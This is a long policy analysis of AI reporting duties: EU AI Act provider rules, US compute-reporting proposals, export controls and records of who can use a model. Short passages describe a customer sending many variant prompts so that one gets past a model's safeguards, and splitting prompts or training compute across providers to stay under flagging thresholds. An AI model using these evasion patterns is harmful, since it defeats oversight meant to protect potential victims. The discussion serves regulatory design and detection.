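The EU's AI Act calls the responsible company the "provider". The provider develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, for example through a download, a cloud service or an app. If C1 built a model for D and D released it under D's name, D would be the provider. D would still be the provider if it uploaded the model to another company's website for others to download.

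The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) extend this test to a consortium, a group of organisations that develop a model together. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* states only that the coordinator "may be the provider".

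Suppose D, C1 and a university train a model together and name D as coordinator. If D also manages the training and releases the model, it is almost certainly the provider. If D only arranges the meetings and C1 releases the model under its own brand, the title of coordinator is weak evidence that D is the provider, and the Commission might decide that C1 is. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

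A consortium that waits until launch to decide who the provider is may already have missed the deadline for notifying the Commission. A provider must give notice within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will. Partners who plan a run of that size can foresee this before training begins, when they may not have decided who will release the model or under what name. It would be safer to name the provider, and the partner that will send the notice, in the consortium agreement.

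Under the market test, the duty can also fall on a company that knows little about how the model was trained. If D explicitly excludes use of its model in the EU and C1 still builds it into a service for EU customers, C1 becomes the provider. C1 would then need training records that only D has, and D might not be contractually obliged to share them. A company that heavily modifies another's model can also become a provider.

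The table below applies the four tests to three situations. In the last column, D and C1 train a model on C1's machines, and C1 sells it under its own name.

| Test | Someone breaks into J's building | D's own model causes harm | The joint model causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model | D, if the intruder reached its weights | D | D and C1 |
| Who controls the venture | Unclear, since no owner of J has a majority | Whoever controls D, which is not I | Depends on the agreement between D and C1 |
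| Who operates the site | The building's operator; C1 for its machines | The cloud on which the model was running | C1 |
| Who places the product on the market | D, if its model is on sale | D | C1 |

### What Stargate's announcement settles

The publicly announced roles in a joint venture may reveal little about which company should report. For example, OpenAI announced its data-centre project, Stargate, on 21 January 2025 as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, would have "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility". The software and cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX would also provide equity, and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son would be chairman. The announcement did not give ownership percentages or define either responsibility. The Information reported soon afterwards that OpenAI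 would hold 40%, but a stake of that size does not by itself establish whether OpenAI would control the company.

OpenAI's "operational responsibility" for Stargate did not mean that it ran every building or machine. By September 2025, OpenAI was using the name Stargate for its whole computing platform, including separate projects with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud provider CoreWeave. Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, began as a $3.4 billion joint venture between the data-centre builder Crusoe and the investors Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle supplied the computing there, and OpenAI ran its models on it.

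If OpenAI trains a frontier model at Abilene, it is the developer under all three state laws. Its own revenue is far above $500 million. Being responsible for the finances doesn't give SoftBank a reporting duty under those laws, even if SoftBank counts as an affiliate. Under EU law, OpenAI would also be the provider of any model it released in the EU under its own name.

The announced roles don't settle who would report an intrusion at the campus. Crusoe or Oracle might notice it first, but the state laws would require a report only from OpenAI, and only if the event met their definition of a critical safety incident. Executive Order 14110 might have covered several of Stargate's partners. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. President Trump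 revoked the order the day before Stargate was announced.

### One reporter, several reporters or a lead reporter

Making one company responsible for reporting is the simplest design, because the authority knows whom to ask and the company cannot blame a partner if it fails to report. This works well when that company has all the facts, as D does for its total training compute, but badly for the suspicious transfer in the invented case, because the evidence is in C1's records.

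Parallel duties would require D and C1 each to report what they find. The benefit depends on how closely each continues to watch for events. Suppose D notices 70% of reportable events and C1 notices 50%, and each company's chance of noticing an event is the same whether or not the other has noticed it. They both miss 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of events, so the authority learns of 85 out of every 100. It receives 120 reports of those 85 events, because both companies report 35 of them, and its staff have to identify the duplicates.

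Now suppose each company relies on the other and checks its records less carefully. D's rate falls to 50% and C1's to 30%. The share that both miss is 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%, so together they catch 65%, less than the 70% D originally caught alone. With D at 50%, C1 would have to stay above 40% for the pair to catch more than D originally did alone.

The result also depends on whether the companies notice the same events. With C1 at its original 50% and D at 70%, they catch 70% of events between them if D notices everything C1 does, and all of them if C1 notices everything D misses. A second duty is most useful when the second company has different records. C1's traffic logs would probably add more than a second team reading D's files.

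Experimental evidence suggests that people act less often when they think others could act. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and then played a recording of someone having a seizure. By the end of the seizure, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, compared with 62% of those who believed there was one other listener and 31% of those who believed there were four others. If listeners act independently at these rates, the chance that at least one gets help is about 86% with two listeners and 84% with five, so the extra listeners would have made almost no difference to whether anyone got help.

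These percentages cannot predict how much less reliably D and C1 would report, because a company with a legal duty and staff paid to watch for incidents differs from a student who hears a stranger in trouble. They do make some decline plausible. Lawmakers can reduce it by giving each company a duty tied to its own records. C1 might have to report unauthorised access to its storage, and D might have to report the loss of its weights. Each would face a penalty for its own failure to report, even if the other had reported. A shared incident number would help the authority match the reports.

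With a lead reporter, C1 would send what it found to D, and D would report for both. At the original illustrative rates, D notices 70 of 100 events and C1 notices 15 that D has missed. If C1 passes on 12 of those 15, D can report 82. If D wrongly decides that one in ten of these is not worth reporting, the authority hears about 74. It receives no duplicates, but a mistake by D can now keep it from learning of an event that C1 had noticed. C1 should therefore keep the right to report directly.

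### A representative who binds every owner

US greenhouse-gas reporting uses a strict form of lead reporter. Under federal regulations (40 CFR 98.4), the owners and operators of each covered facility select exactly one person as its designated representative, through an agreement that binds them all. They may also name one alternate. After questioning the staff responsible for the data, the representative signs and submits the facility's reports and certifies under penalty of law that, to the best of his or her knowledge, they are true and complete.

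The representative's actions and omissions legally bind every owner and operator, even owners not named in the certificate that appoints the representative, and regardless of any private agreement between them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does not settle disputes between the owners about the representative's authority, so it can rely on a signature without reading the joint-venture contract.

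In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for most of the facilities covered by its greenhouse-gas programme, arguing that the law did not require it to collect the data and that companies would save money. Neither argument is about the use of a representative. The EPA's acid-rain programme, which dates from the 1990s, uses the same arrangement.

Suppose a similar rule covered J, and investor I, D, C1 and the building's operator chose D's head of security as their representative, with an alternate from C1. The building's operator reports a break-in to D's head of security, who forgets to tell the authority. All four companies have then failed to report, including investor I, which receives only J's accounts. Before agreeing to this arrangement, investor I would want a copy of every report and a promise from D to cover any fine. The rule would give a passive investor a reason to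 ask about security, but it would also make it pay for mistakes it had little chance of preventing.

Incidents are also harder to report than emissions. A facility can calculate its yearly emissions from fuel records and has months to check them, whereas the state AI laws allow only days or hours for an incident report. J's representative would need someone on duty at all times and permission to file before all the facts were known. New York and Illinois already require large developers to name three contacts for official questions. Those contacts cannot bind a developer's partners, but a state could base a lead-reporter rule on the same form.

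A lead reporter may also see information that competition law or a contract would keep from it. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, addresses a similar problem among companies that make the same substance by having a lead registrant submit the shared hazard data while each company separately submits its own identity, quantities and uses. A company can also file hazard data separately if sharing them would cause it substantial commercial harm. In the invented case, D could file the common account of a break-in while C1 sent its traffic records directly to the authority under the same incident number.

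The law could keep C1 responsible for reporting until the authority confirms to C1 that D has filed. C1 would then have a reason to check on D, and the authority would receive a second report only if C1 did not get that confirmation.

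## Reporting compute use when training is spread over several providers

A training run can use several providers, and each provider's records may show only part of the compute. An authority that wants the total must either ask a company that knows how much each provider supplied, or collect the figures from all the providers and add them up.

### Total FLOP and cluster speed

Some thresholds, such as the one in US rules on investment in foreign AI companies, are based on the total FLOP that a company has used or plans to use, while others are based on the speed of a computing cluster, whether or not anyone is using it.

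A developer can calculate its total without consulting any cloud provider. Training on text takes roughly six FLOP for each weight in the model and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

If D trains a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens, the run takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. D has to add the compute for those stages from its own logs. A cloud provider normally knows neither the number of weights nor the number of tokens, so it cannot use the formula.

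The owner of a cluster can calculate its top speed by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed. For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips that each run at up to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has a top speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If the chips average 40% of that, they perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s therefore identifies owners with enough equipment to train a frontier model in about a month, whether or not anyone has used it to do so.

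Two companies can count the same work differently. A chip often multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step, which a company could count as one operation or two. Many chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a cluster can exceed a speed threshold with 8-bit numbers but not with 16-bit numbers.

### Executive Order 14110 and the two Commerce proposals

The United States tried to give developers, cluster owners and cloud providers separate duties through Executive Order 14110. Developers of potentially dangerous models would have had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of safety tests. Anyone who possessed a very large computing cluster would have had to report it. Cloud providers would have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

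The order set interim thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. For clusters, the threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second.

Commerce began on 26 January 2024 with a mandatory survey of companies it believed were developing such models or planning to. Three days later, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, published a proposal titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers, much as banks do.

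A provider would also have had to report a foreign customer's large training run if it had "knowledge" of the run. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge included awareness that such a run was highly probable, and Commerce could infer that awareness from wilful blindness. A provider could not have avoided the duty by ignoring obvious signs of a large run, though this definition alone would not have required it to search a customer's files.

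The second proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, would have required US developers and cluster owners to notify BIS each quarter if they planned a training run within six months that would use more than 10²⁶ operations. The same duty would have applied to anyone planning to acquire a cluster faster than 10²⁰ operations a second with links above 300 Gbit/s. The proposal counted a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, which settled one of the counting problems, but it did not specify a number format.

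BIS would have replied to each notice with questions about training, security and safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to supply anything missing from its answer and 7 days to respond to requests for clarification. After its last reportable activity, it would have had to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing new to report.

Link speed matters because machines that train a model together constantly exchange updates. The order had counted only machines in a single data centre with links above 100 Gbit/s. The proposal dropped the single-data-centre condition, which might have brought in clusters spread over neighbouring buildings, but its higher speed threshold would have excluded some slower networks.

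The proposal's term "possession" would have been hard to apply to the venture in the invented case. C1 owns the chips in J's building and would have had to report them, while J owns only the building. D rents the chips, and the proposal did not explain whether a customer with exclusive use of a cluster possesses it.

Industry groups objected mainly to the frequency of reports. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, also wanted less frequent reports, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual ones. BIS had estimated that reporting would take about 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. CCIA and SIIA both called this far too low, but neither offered its own figure. Even if the work took three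 times as long, each company would need about half of one employee's working year, a small cost for a company that can pay for 10²⁶ operations.

CCIA and SIIA had stronger concerns about measurement. CCIA pointed out that the proposal did not make clear which activities counted as a "training run". Both associations asked BIS to adopt the Frontier Model Forum's principles for calculating compute, so that companies doing the same work would report the same number. They also objected to sending sensitive information by email. SIIA warned that an intruder with access to an inbox could find both an encrypted attachment and its password, even if the two were sent separately.

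Other groups thought that quarterly reports might come too late. The *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, recommended extra reports for sudden advances between the regular dates. Suppose D sends its notice on 15 April, decides five days later to start a run on 1 May, and finishes in mid-June. Its next notice is due on 15 July, a month after the run ends, and BIS may wait until mid-August for answers. Under annual reporting, the delay could be most of a year.

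IAPS also wanted a voluntary channel for company staff and outsiders. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, recommended a confidential channel for workers and a registry of large chip clusters. A registry could help an authority find unreported clusters, but it would not show what was being trained on them.

Omaar argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that compute thresholds could miss capable models and burden open-source projects. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in December 2024, supports the first concern. It uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of the proposed threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported results close to those of leading US models. Regulators can easily use a compute threshold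 to decide which companies to question first, but it is a poor measure of what those companies' models can do.

BIS does not appear to have finalised either proposal, before or after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the September proposal as unfinished in November 2024. More than a year later, FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, an unofficial index of federal rules, showed no other document in the proposal's file. BIS would have had to publish a final rule in the Federal Register, so this is fairly good evidence that it had not finalised the September proposal.

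The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. A statute would have survived the revocation. BIS instead relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. A later administration could use that act again, if Congress keeps renewing it, but would have to start a new rulemaking.

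In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the January 2024 proposal as not enacted. Part of the proposal's legal basis remains. According to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the requirement that US providers check their customers' identities came from an order on cyberattacks that Trump issued in January 2021. The duty to report foreign training runs came from a later order, which he has since revoked.

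### One run on two clouds

Suppose both proposals had become law, and D, a US company, trained its 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model in two stages. C1's cluster has a top speed just over 10²⁰ FLOP/s and averages 40% of that speed, so it performs the first 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 days. D then copies the weights to C2, whose cluster has a top speed of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At the same 40% average, C2 performs the remaining 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 24 days.

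The run is 20% over the 10²⁶ threshold, but C1 has supplied only 70% of the threshold amount and C2 only 50%, so neither can see that D has passed the threshold. The table compares the proposed duties with two that would also apply to US customers.

| Duty | Does it catch D's run? | What the authority learns |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports its runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | The total, if D counts correctly and honestly |
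| Owner reports clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | It catches C1's cluster, but not C2's | Where C1's cluster is and how fast it is, but not what it trained |
| Cloud provider reports foreign customers' largest runs | No, because D is a US company | Nothing |
| Cloud provider reports any customer's run above 10²⁶ FLOP | No | Nothing |
| Cloud provider reports any customer's use above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, in two parts | An estimate from each cloud, which the authority must add |

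If D were foreign, the answer in the third row would depend on what C1 knew. C1 could not tell from its own 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the run would exceed 10²⁶. But if D had told C1 that it would finish the model on another cloud, C1 might have been aware of a high probability that the total would pass the threshold.

If a training run that uses more than a total T of compute is split among n providers, at least one must supply more than T/n, so lawmakers can calculate how far to lower each provider's reporting threshold. Anthropic, for example, has named six companies that provide it with computing capacity. To guarantee that at least one of six providers reports a run above 10²⁶ FLOP, each would need a threshold of about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One report would be enough for the authority to ask the developer about the rest of the run. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer adds a seventh provider,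 and a lower threshold also makes providers report more customers whose work is of no interest to the authority.

The provider's threshold also needs to apply to a fixed period, such as 90 days, because a provider can see how many chips a customer used each day but may not know when one training run ended and another began.

Reports from C1 and C2 would also give the authority a weak check on D's figure. From their billing records, the authority could calculate the most the chips could have done at top speed, about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But D could still report 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the threshold, because chips averaging 30% of top speed would have produced the same bills.

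If the providers could measure the work to within 10% by reading the chips' activity counters, they would put the total between 1.08 and 1.32 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold even at the low end. D could reply, however, that a fifth of the work was for failed experiments and serving older models, leaving 9.6 × 10²⁵ for the run. The provider reports would give the authority reason to question D, but it would need D's training logs to test that answer.

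### Cloud providers as regulatory intermediaries

Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers do more than report. They compared providers to airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding. Providers would secure data centres and help prevent theft of model weights. They would also record large customers' compute use and verify customers' identities and certain facts about their work. In some cases they would enforce the rules by restricting a customer's access to chips.

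In the invented case, C1 would keep a record of D's chip-hours, compare them with the part of the run that D reported, and stop serving D if the authority ordered it to. The proposal would extend the order's checks on foreign customers to domestic customers that use frontier amounts of compute. It would also cover companies that train in their own data centres, so a developer could not avoid the checks by classifying its computing as internal.

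Privacy is a weaker objection to record keeping than to verification, because record keeping uses data that providers already collect, while verification can require access to a customer's code and data. Few customers rent enough chips to be affected by either. Foreign governments might also hesitate to use a US cloud provider that reports to the US government, and Heim and colleagues acknowledged that such oversight could affect US providers' ability to sell abroad.

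Splitting one run has become easier since 2024. A developer can already train in stages and copy the weights from one cloud to the next, as D does. Training on two clouds at once used to require very fast links between them. In January 2025, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a method that, in tests on models with billions of weights, gave similar results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Later that year, Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan warned that such methods could help developers divide a run so that each part stays below a threshold. They compared this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid having it reported.

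These methods also make training harder to recognise from its network traffic, because a run on several clouds would use smaller clusters that regularly exchange data with outside systems.

Reinforcement learning is even harder for a provider to identify as training, because the model spends much of the time producing answers, which can look like serving customers. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released a model with 32 billion weights that it had trained with reinforcement learning on computers around the world. The September 2024 proposal counted reinforcement learning as training, so a developer would have had to report it even if no provider could recognise it.

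Classification errors matter most for enforcement. Suppose cloud providers host 1,000 large workloads, of which 20 are reportable training runs. A classifier that correctly identifies 95% of each kind would flag 19 of the 20 runs and 49 of the other 980 workloads, so only 28% of the 68 flagged workloads would be reportable. An authority could reasonably send questions to all 68 customers, but a provider that cut them all off would stop 49 that had done nothing wrong.

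Better technical checks may reduce these errors. In July 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues, including Heim, described six ways for governments to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI work, using features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. They cautioned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

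Enforcement also creates a conflict of interest when the provider sells its own models. If Google could decide alone that Anthropic had broken a rule, it could interrupt a rival's training at a critical time. Requiring an order from the authority, with a quick appeal, would reduce that risk. Record keeping doesn't require the provider to judge whether a customer has broken a rule, so it is the easiest of the four roles to defend on present evidence.

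### EU notification and the one-third rule

Splitting training among cloud providers does not change the EU's notification duty at 10²⁵ FLOP, because the company that releases the model must add up the compute used across all of them. On C1's cluster, D would pass the threshold in about three days.

Under the preamble to the AI Act, computing used to generate synthetic training data also counts toward the total. Suppose D uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on C2 to generate practice problems, then 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on C1 to train a small model on them. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so D must notify the Commission, though the training alone would have stayed below the threshold. C2 may know only that D was running a model to generate text.

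The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies another's model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. C1 would therefore generally become a provider if it used more than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify D's 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model.

If C1 does not know D's total and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the threshold for the original model's category. That is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a model in the EU's most heavily regulated category, and a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, for other general-purpose models.

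| What C1 knows | Limit for modifying D's model | Result if C1 uses 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| D's total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | C1 does not become a provider |
| Only that the model is in the most heavily regulated category | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | C1 becomes a provider |

The fallback makes C1's limit twelve times lower, so C1 has a good reason to ask D for the figure. C1 usually cannot gain by not knowing it. A model that reached the category through its compute must have used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, so a third of its true total cannot be below the fallback. The exception is a model that the Commission puts in the category for other reasons.

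D may refuse to answer. The AI Act requires D to document its training compute for the Commission's AI Office, but compute is not on the list of information that D must give companies building on its model. Before starting work, C1 should therefore obtain either the compute figure from D or a written statement that C1's planned modification would use less than a third of that compute. The statement would be enough for C1 to apply the rule and would reveal less about D's methods than the figure would.

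### US controls on the remote use of chips

In US federal law, the newest duties on data-centre operators come from export controls, which focus on who uses the chips and seldom on which model those users train. US companies have generally needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country because BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, January 2026).

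BIS had already used other powers to cover some of these arrangements. In May 2025 it warned that a company might need a licence, or face penalties, if it knew that chips would be used to train AI models in certain circumstances, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. At the same time, BIS stopped enforcing a January 2025 rule that would have controlled chip exports worldwide. Commerce later drafted another worldwide permit system but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

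A separate rule of January 2026 let BIS decide case by case whether to license sales of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, instead of presuming refusal. One condition was that buyers check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The rule's conditions apply to buyers who need a licence and do not create a general reporting duty for cloud providers.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS control remote access to chips as well as their physical export. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), it would apply where use of an item could pose a "serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026), and the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

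BIS issued its own rule on 16 November, using the existing power over chip exports. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described it as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before considering public comments. According to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer covered chips to a data centre that will give certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any of 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

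Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that runs twice as fast with numbers half as long gets the same score, so the number format makes little difference. The threshold of 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of top speed, those chips would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The threshold therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

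The rule also creates an information-access duty by requiring data centres and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. If J's building were in Malaysia, a chip supplier might have to ask C1 about its customers, and C1 would need to know who owned D as well as D's name. Operators that already serve companies covered by the rule have 90 days from its effective date to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. Reports differ on that date. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) said the rule took effect immediately, while The Vanguard USA said it would take effect on publication in the Federal Register.

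The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, shows why a chip seller's records may not be enough to identify who uses the chips. The US Commerce Department began investigating possible export violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. US officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal investigation. Megaspeed told NPR that its business was lawful (*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Nvidia's records could show how many chips it had sold, but the authorities would need Megaspeed's records to learn who was using them.

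The November rule may not cover some remote use, such as a Chinese company renting chips that stay in Virginia, because no chip is exported. The Remote Access Security Act would cover that case, because its definition of remote access, as summarised by Congress Docket, includes a foreign person using an item over the internet from another location. Another House bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so a provider could choose not to report a customer it wanted to keep.

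A customer could also still split its compute among providers and stay below the November threshold, which applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. A customer that rented 700 H100 chips from each of ten unrelated operators would have 7,000 in total but might stay below the threshold at every site. Each operator could check the customer's ownership correctly and still not know about the other nine. Commerce could discover the total only by comparing the operators' records or by making the customer disclose all of its suppliers.

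## Tracking who can use a model or reach its weights

Chip rules can help an authority identify who can train a large model, but someone can misuse a finished model without renting any chips. To trace that person, the authority needs to know which company gave them access and which company kept the records.

### Four kinds of access

Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy the model, alter it or strip out its safeguards. A company that runs the model for customers decides who may send it prompts. Someone who uses the model through an interface, such as an app or an API (which lets programs exchange requests and answers), sees only its output. Testers may get access to the model before release, sometimes without its usual safeguards.

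| Access | Who grants it | Who keeps the records | Who could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | The developer | The developer and any host, each for its own copy | Whichever company stores the copy concerned |
| Running the model for customers | The developer, by contract | The host | The host; the developer only if the host tells it |
| Using it through an interface | The company that runs the service | That company, and a deploying business for its own users | Either of them |
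| Testing it before release | The developer | The developer for use of the model, the tester for its methods and results | Both, though a confidentiality agreement may restrict the tester |

The table applies when the developer keeps its weights private. If D published them, anyone could run the model, and no company would have a list of the model's users.

A developer that sells access to its model through a cloud provider may be unable to inspect the provider's copy. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from many developers through its Bedrock service. AWS says each developer's models run in accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot enter. If someone stole Claude's weights from one of these accounts, the theft would not appear in Anthropic's own access logs, and Anthropic could not report it unless AWS told the company about it.

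Access records also need to identify the version of the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of its most capable models and the policies for them, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as generally available and Mythos 5.2 as limited to approved partners. In versions 5 and 5.1, Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, but Fable had extra safeguards, particularly against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. An investigator would want to know which one a suspect had used.

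Developers can also refuse access to testers, including government ones. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

### Tracing a suspicious customer

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required that prompts to its most capable models, and the models' answers, be stored for at least 30 days. One reason it gives is that some attacks may be visible only to someone who can compare many requests. For example, a customer who wants help breaking into a company's network might send Claude hundreds of slightly different versions of the same request, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Each request may look harmless on its own.

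X can buy Fable 5.1 directly from Anthropic or through two AWS services, Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). The table draws on Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and *Data retention*. The entries on account details and on who can cut off a Claude Platform customer are inferences from how the companies sell the services.

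| Question | Directly from Anthropic | Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has X's account details? | Anthropic | Probably both companies | AWS |
| Who holds the prompts? | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
| For how long? | 30 days, or longer if a safety system flags them or the law requires it | The same | Up to 30 days |
| Whose staff may read them? | A small group of Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag | The same | AWS reviewers, after a flag |
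| Who can cut X off? | Anthropic | Anthropic, and probably AWS | AWS, and possibly Anthropic's automated systems |

If X buys directly from Anthropic, the company has everything it needs to act. Its software flags the pattern, a reviewer reads the conversation, and Anthropic closes the account. Anthropic could also give an authority X's payment details and prompts together.

On Bedrock, AWS would do this work. It can email X to ask about the suspicious use and suspend X's access if X has broken the terms or does not reply. AWS says it doesn't share the stored prompts with the developer. Yet Anthropic says its enforcement systems apply to all traffic, wherever customers use the model. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's safety software runs inside AWS and blocks requests without sending their text to Anthropic. But the terms don't specify how much Anthropic would learn about X.

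Who holds the prompts has also changed. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June, Bedrock customers had to agree to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. By October, AWS had replaced this with its own review and said that it shared no content with developers. An authority investigating X would therefore need the terms that applied on the day of each prompt.

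Anthropic says Google also keeps the stored prompts of customers who use Claude through Google's cloud. Customers of Microsoft's equivalent, Foundry, choose a retention setting for each subscription, but Anthropic does not say the same about where their prompts are kept.

The rules also depend on the developer. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the requests that an automated classifier has flagged. If X sent 400 versions of a prompt and the classifier flagged 20, AWS would have only those 20 to examine, whereas it would have all 400 for Fable 5.1.

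X could also split the attack between routes, much as a developer can split a training run between clouds. Suppose each company's software flags any customer who sends 300 similar prompts in 30 days. X could send 250 directly to Anthropic and 250 through Bedrock without being flagged by either company.

Thirty days of stored prompts may be too few for an investigation. If X is active from 1 to 20 March and the victim discovers the break-in on 10 April, the company has by then deleted X's unflagged prompts from before 11 March, and it will delete the last of them on 19 April. An authority has only days to order the company to preserve those that remain, so it has to know at once whether to contact Anthropic or AWS.

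### When customers keep their own prompts

Business customers disliked the 30-day rule, especially those with confidential data and contracts that had promised zero retention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic discusses Fable's retention problems on page 49 of its S-1, and lists them among the reasons for the company's weaker third quarter. The discussion is apparently one of the filing's risk factors, which begin on page 26. Investors can learn from it that Anthropic may lose sales because of retention, but customers must check Anthropic's service policies to find out who holds their prompts.

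Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic planned to release an early version of a system that lets business customers store their own prompts. The customer keeps 30 days of prompts and answers in its own cloud storage and holds the encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversations. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot read the data.

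This could work well against outsiders. If a thief steals a bank employee's password and uses the bank's Claude account to plan an attack, the bank has a strong reason to read the alert and stop the thief. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists stolen credentials among the problems the system should detect.

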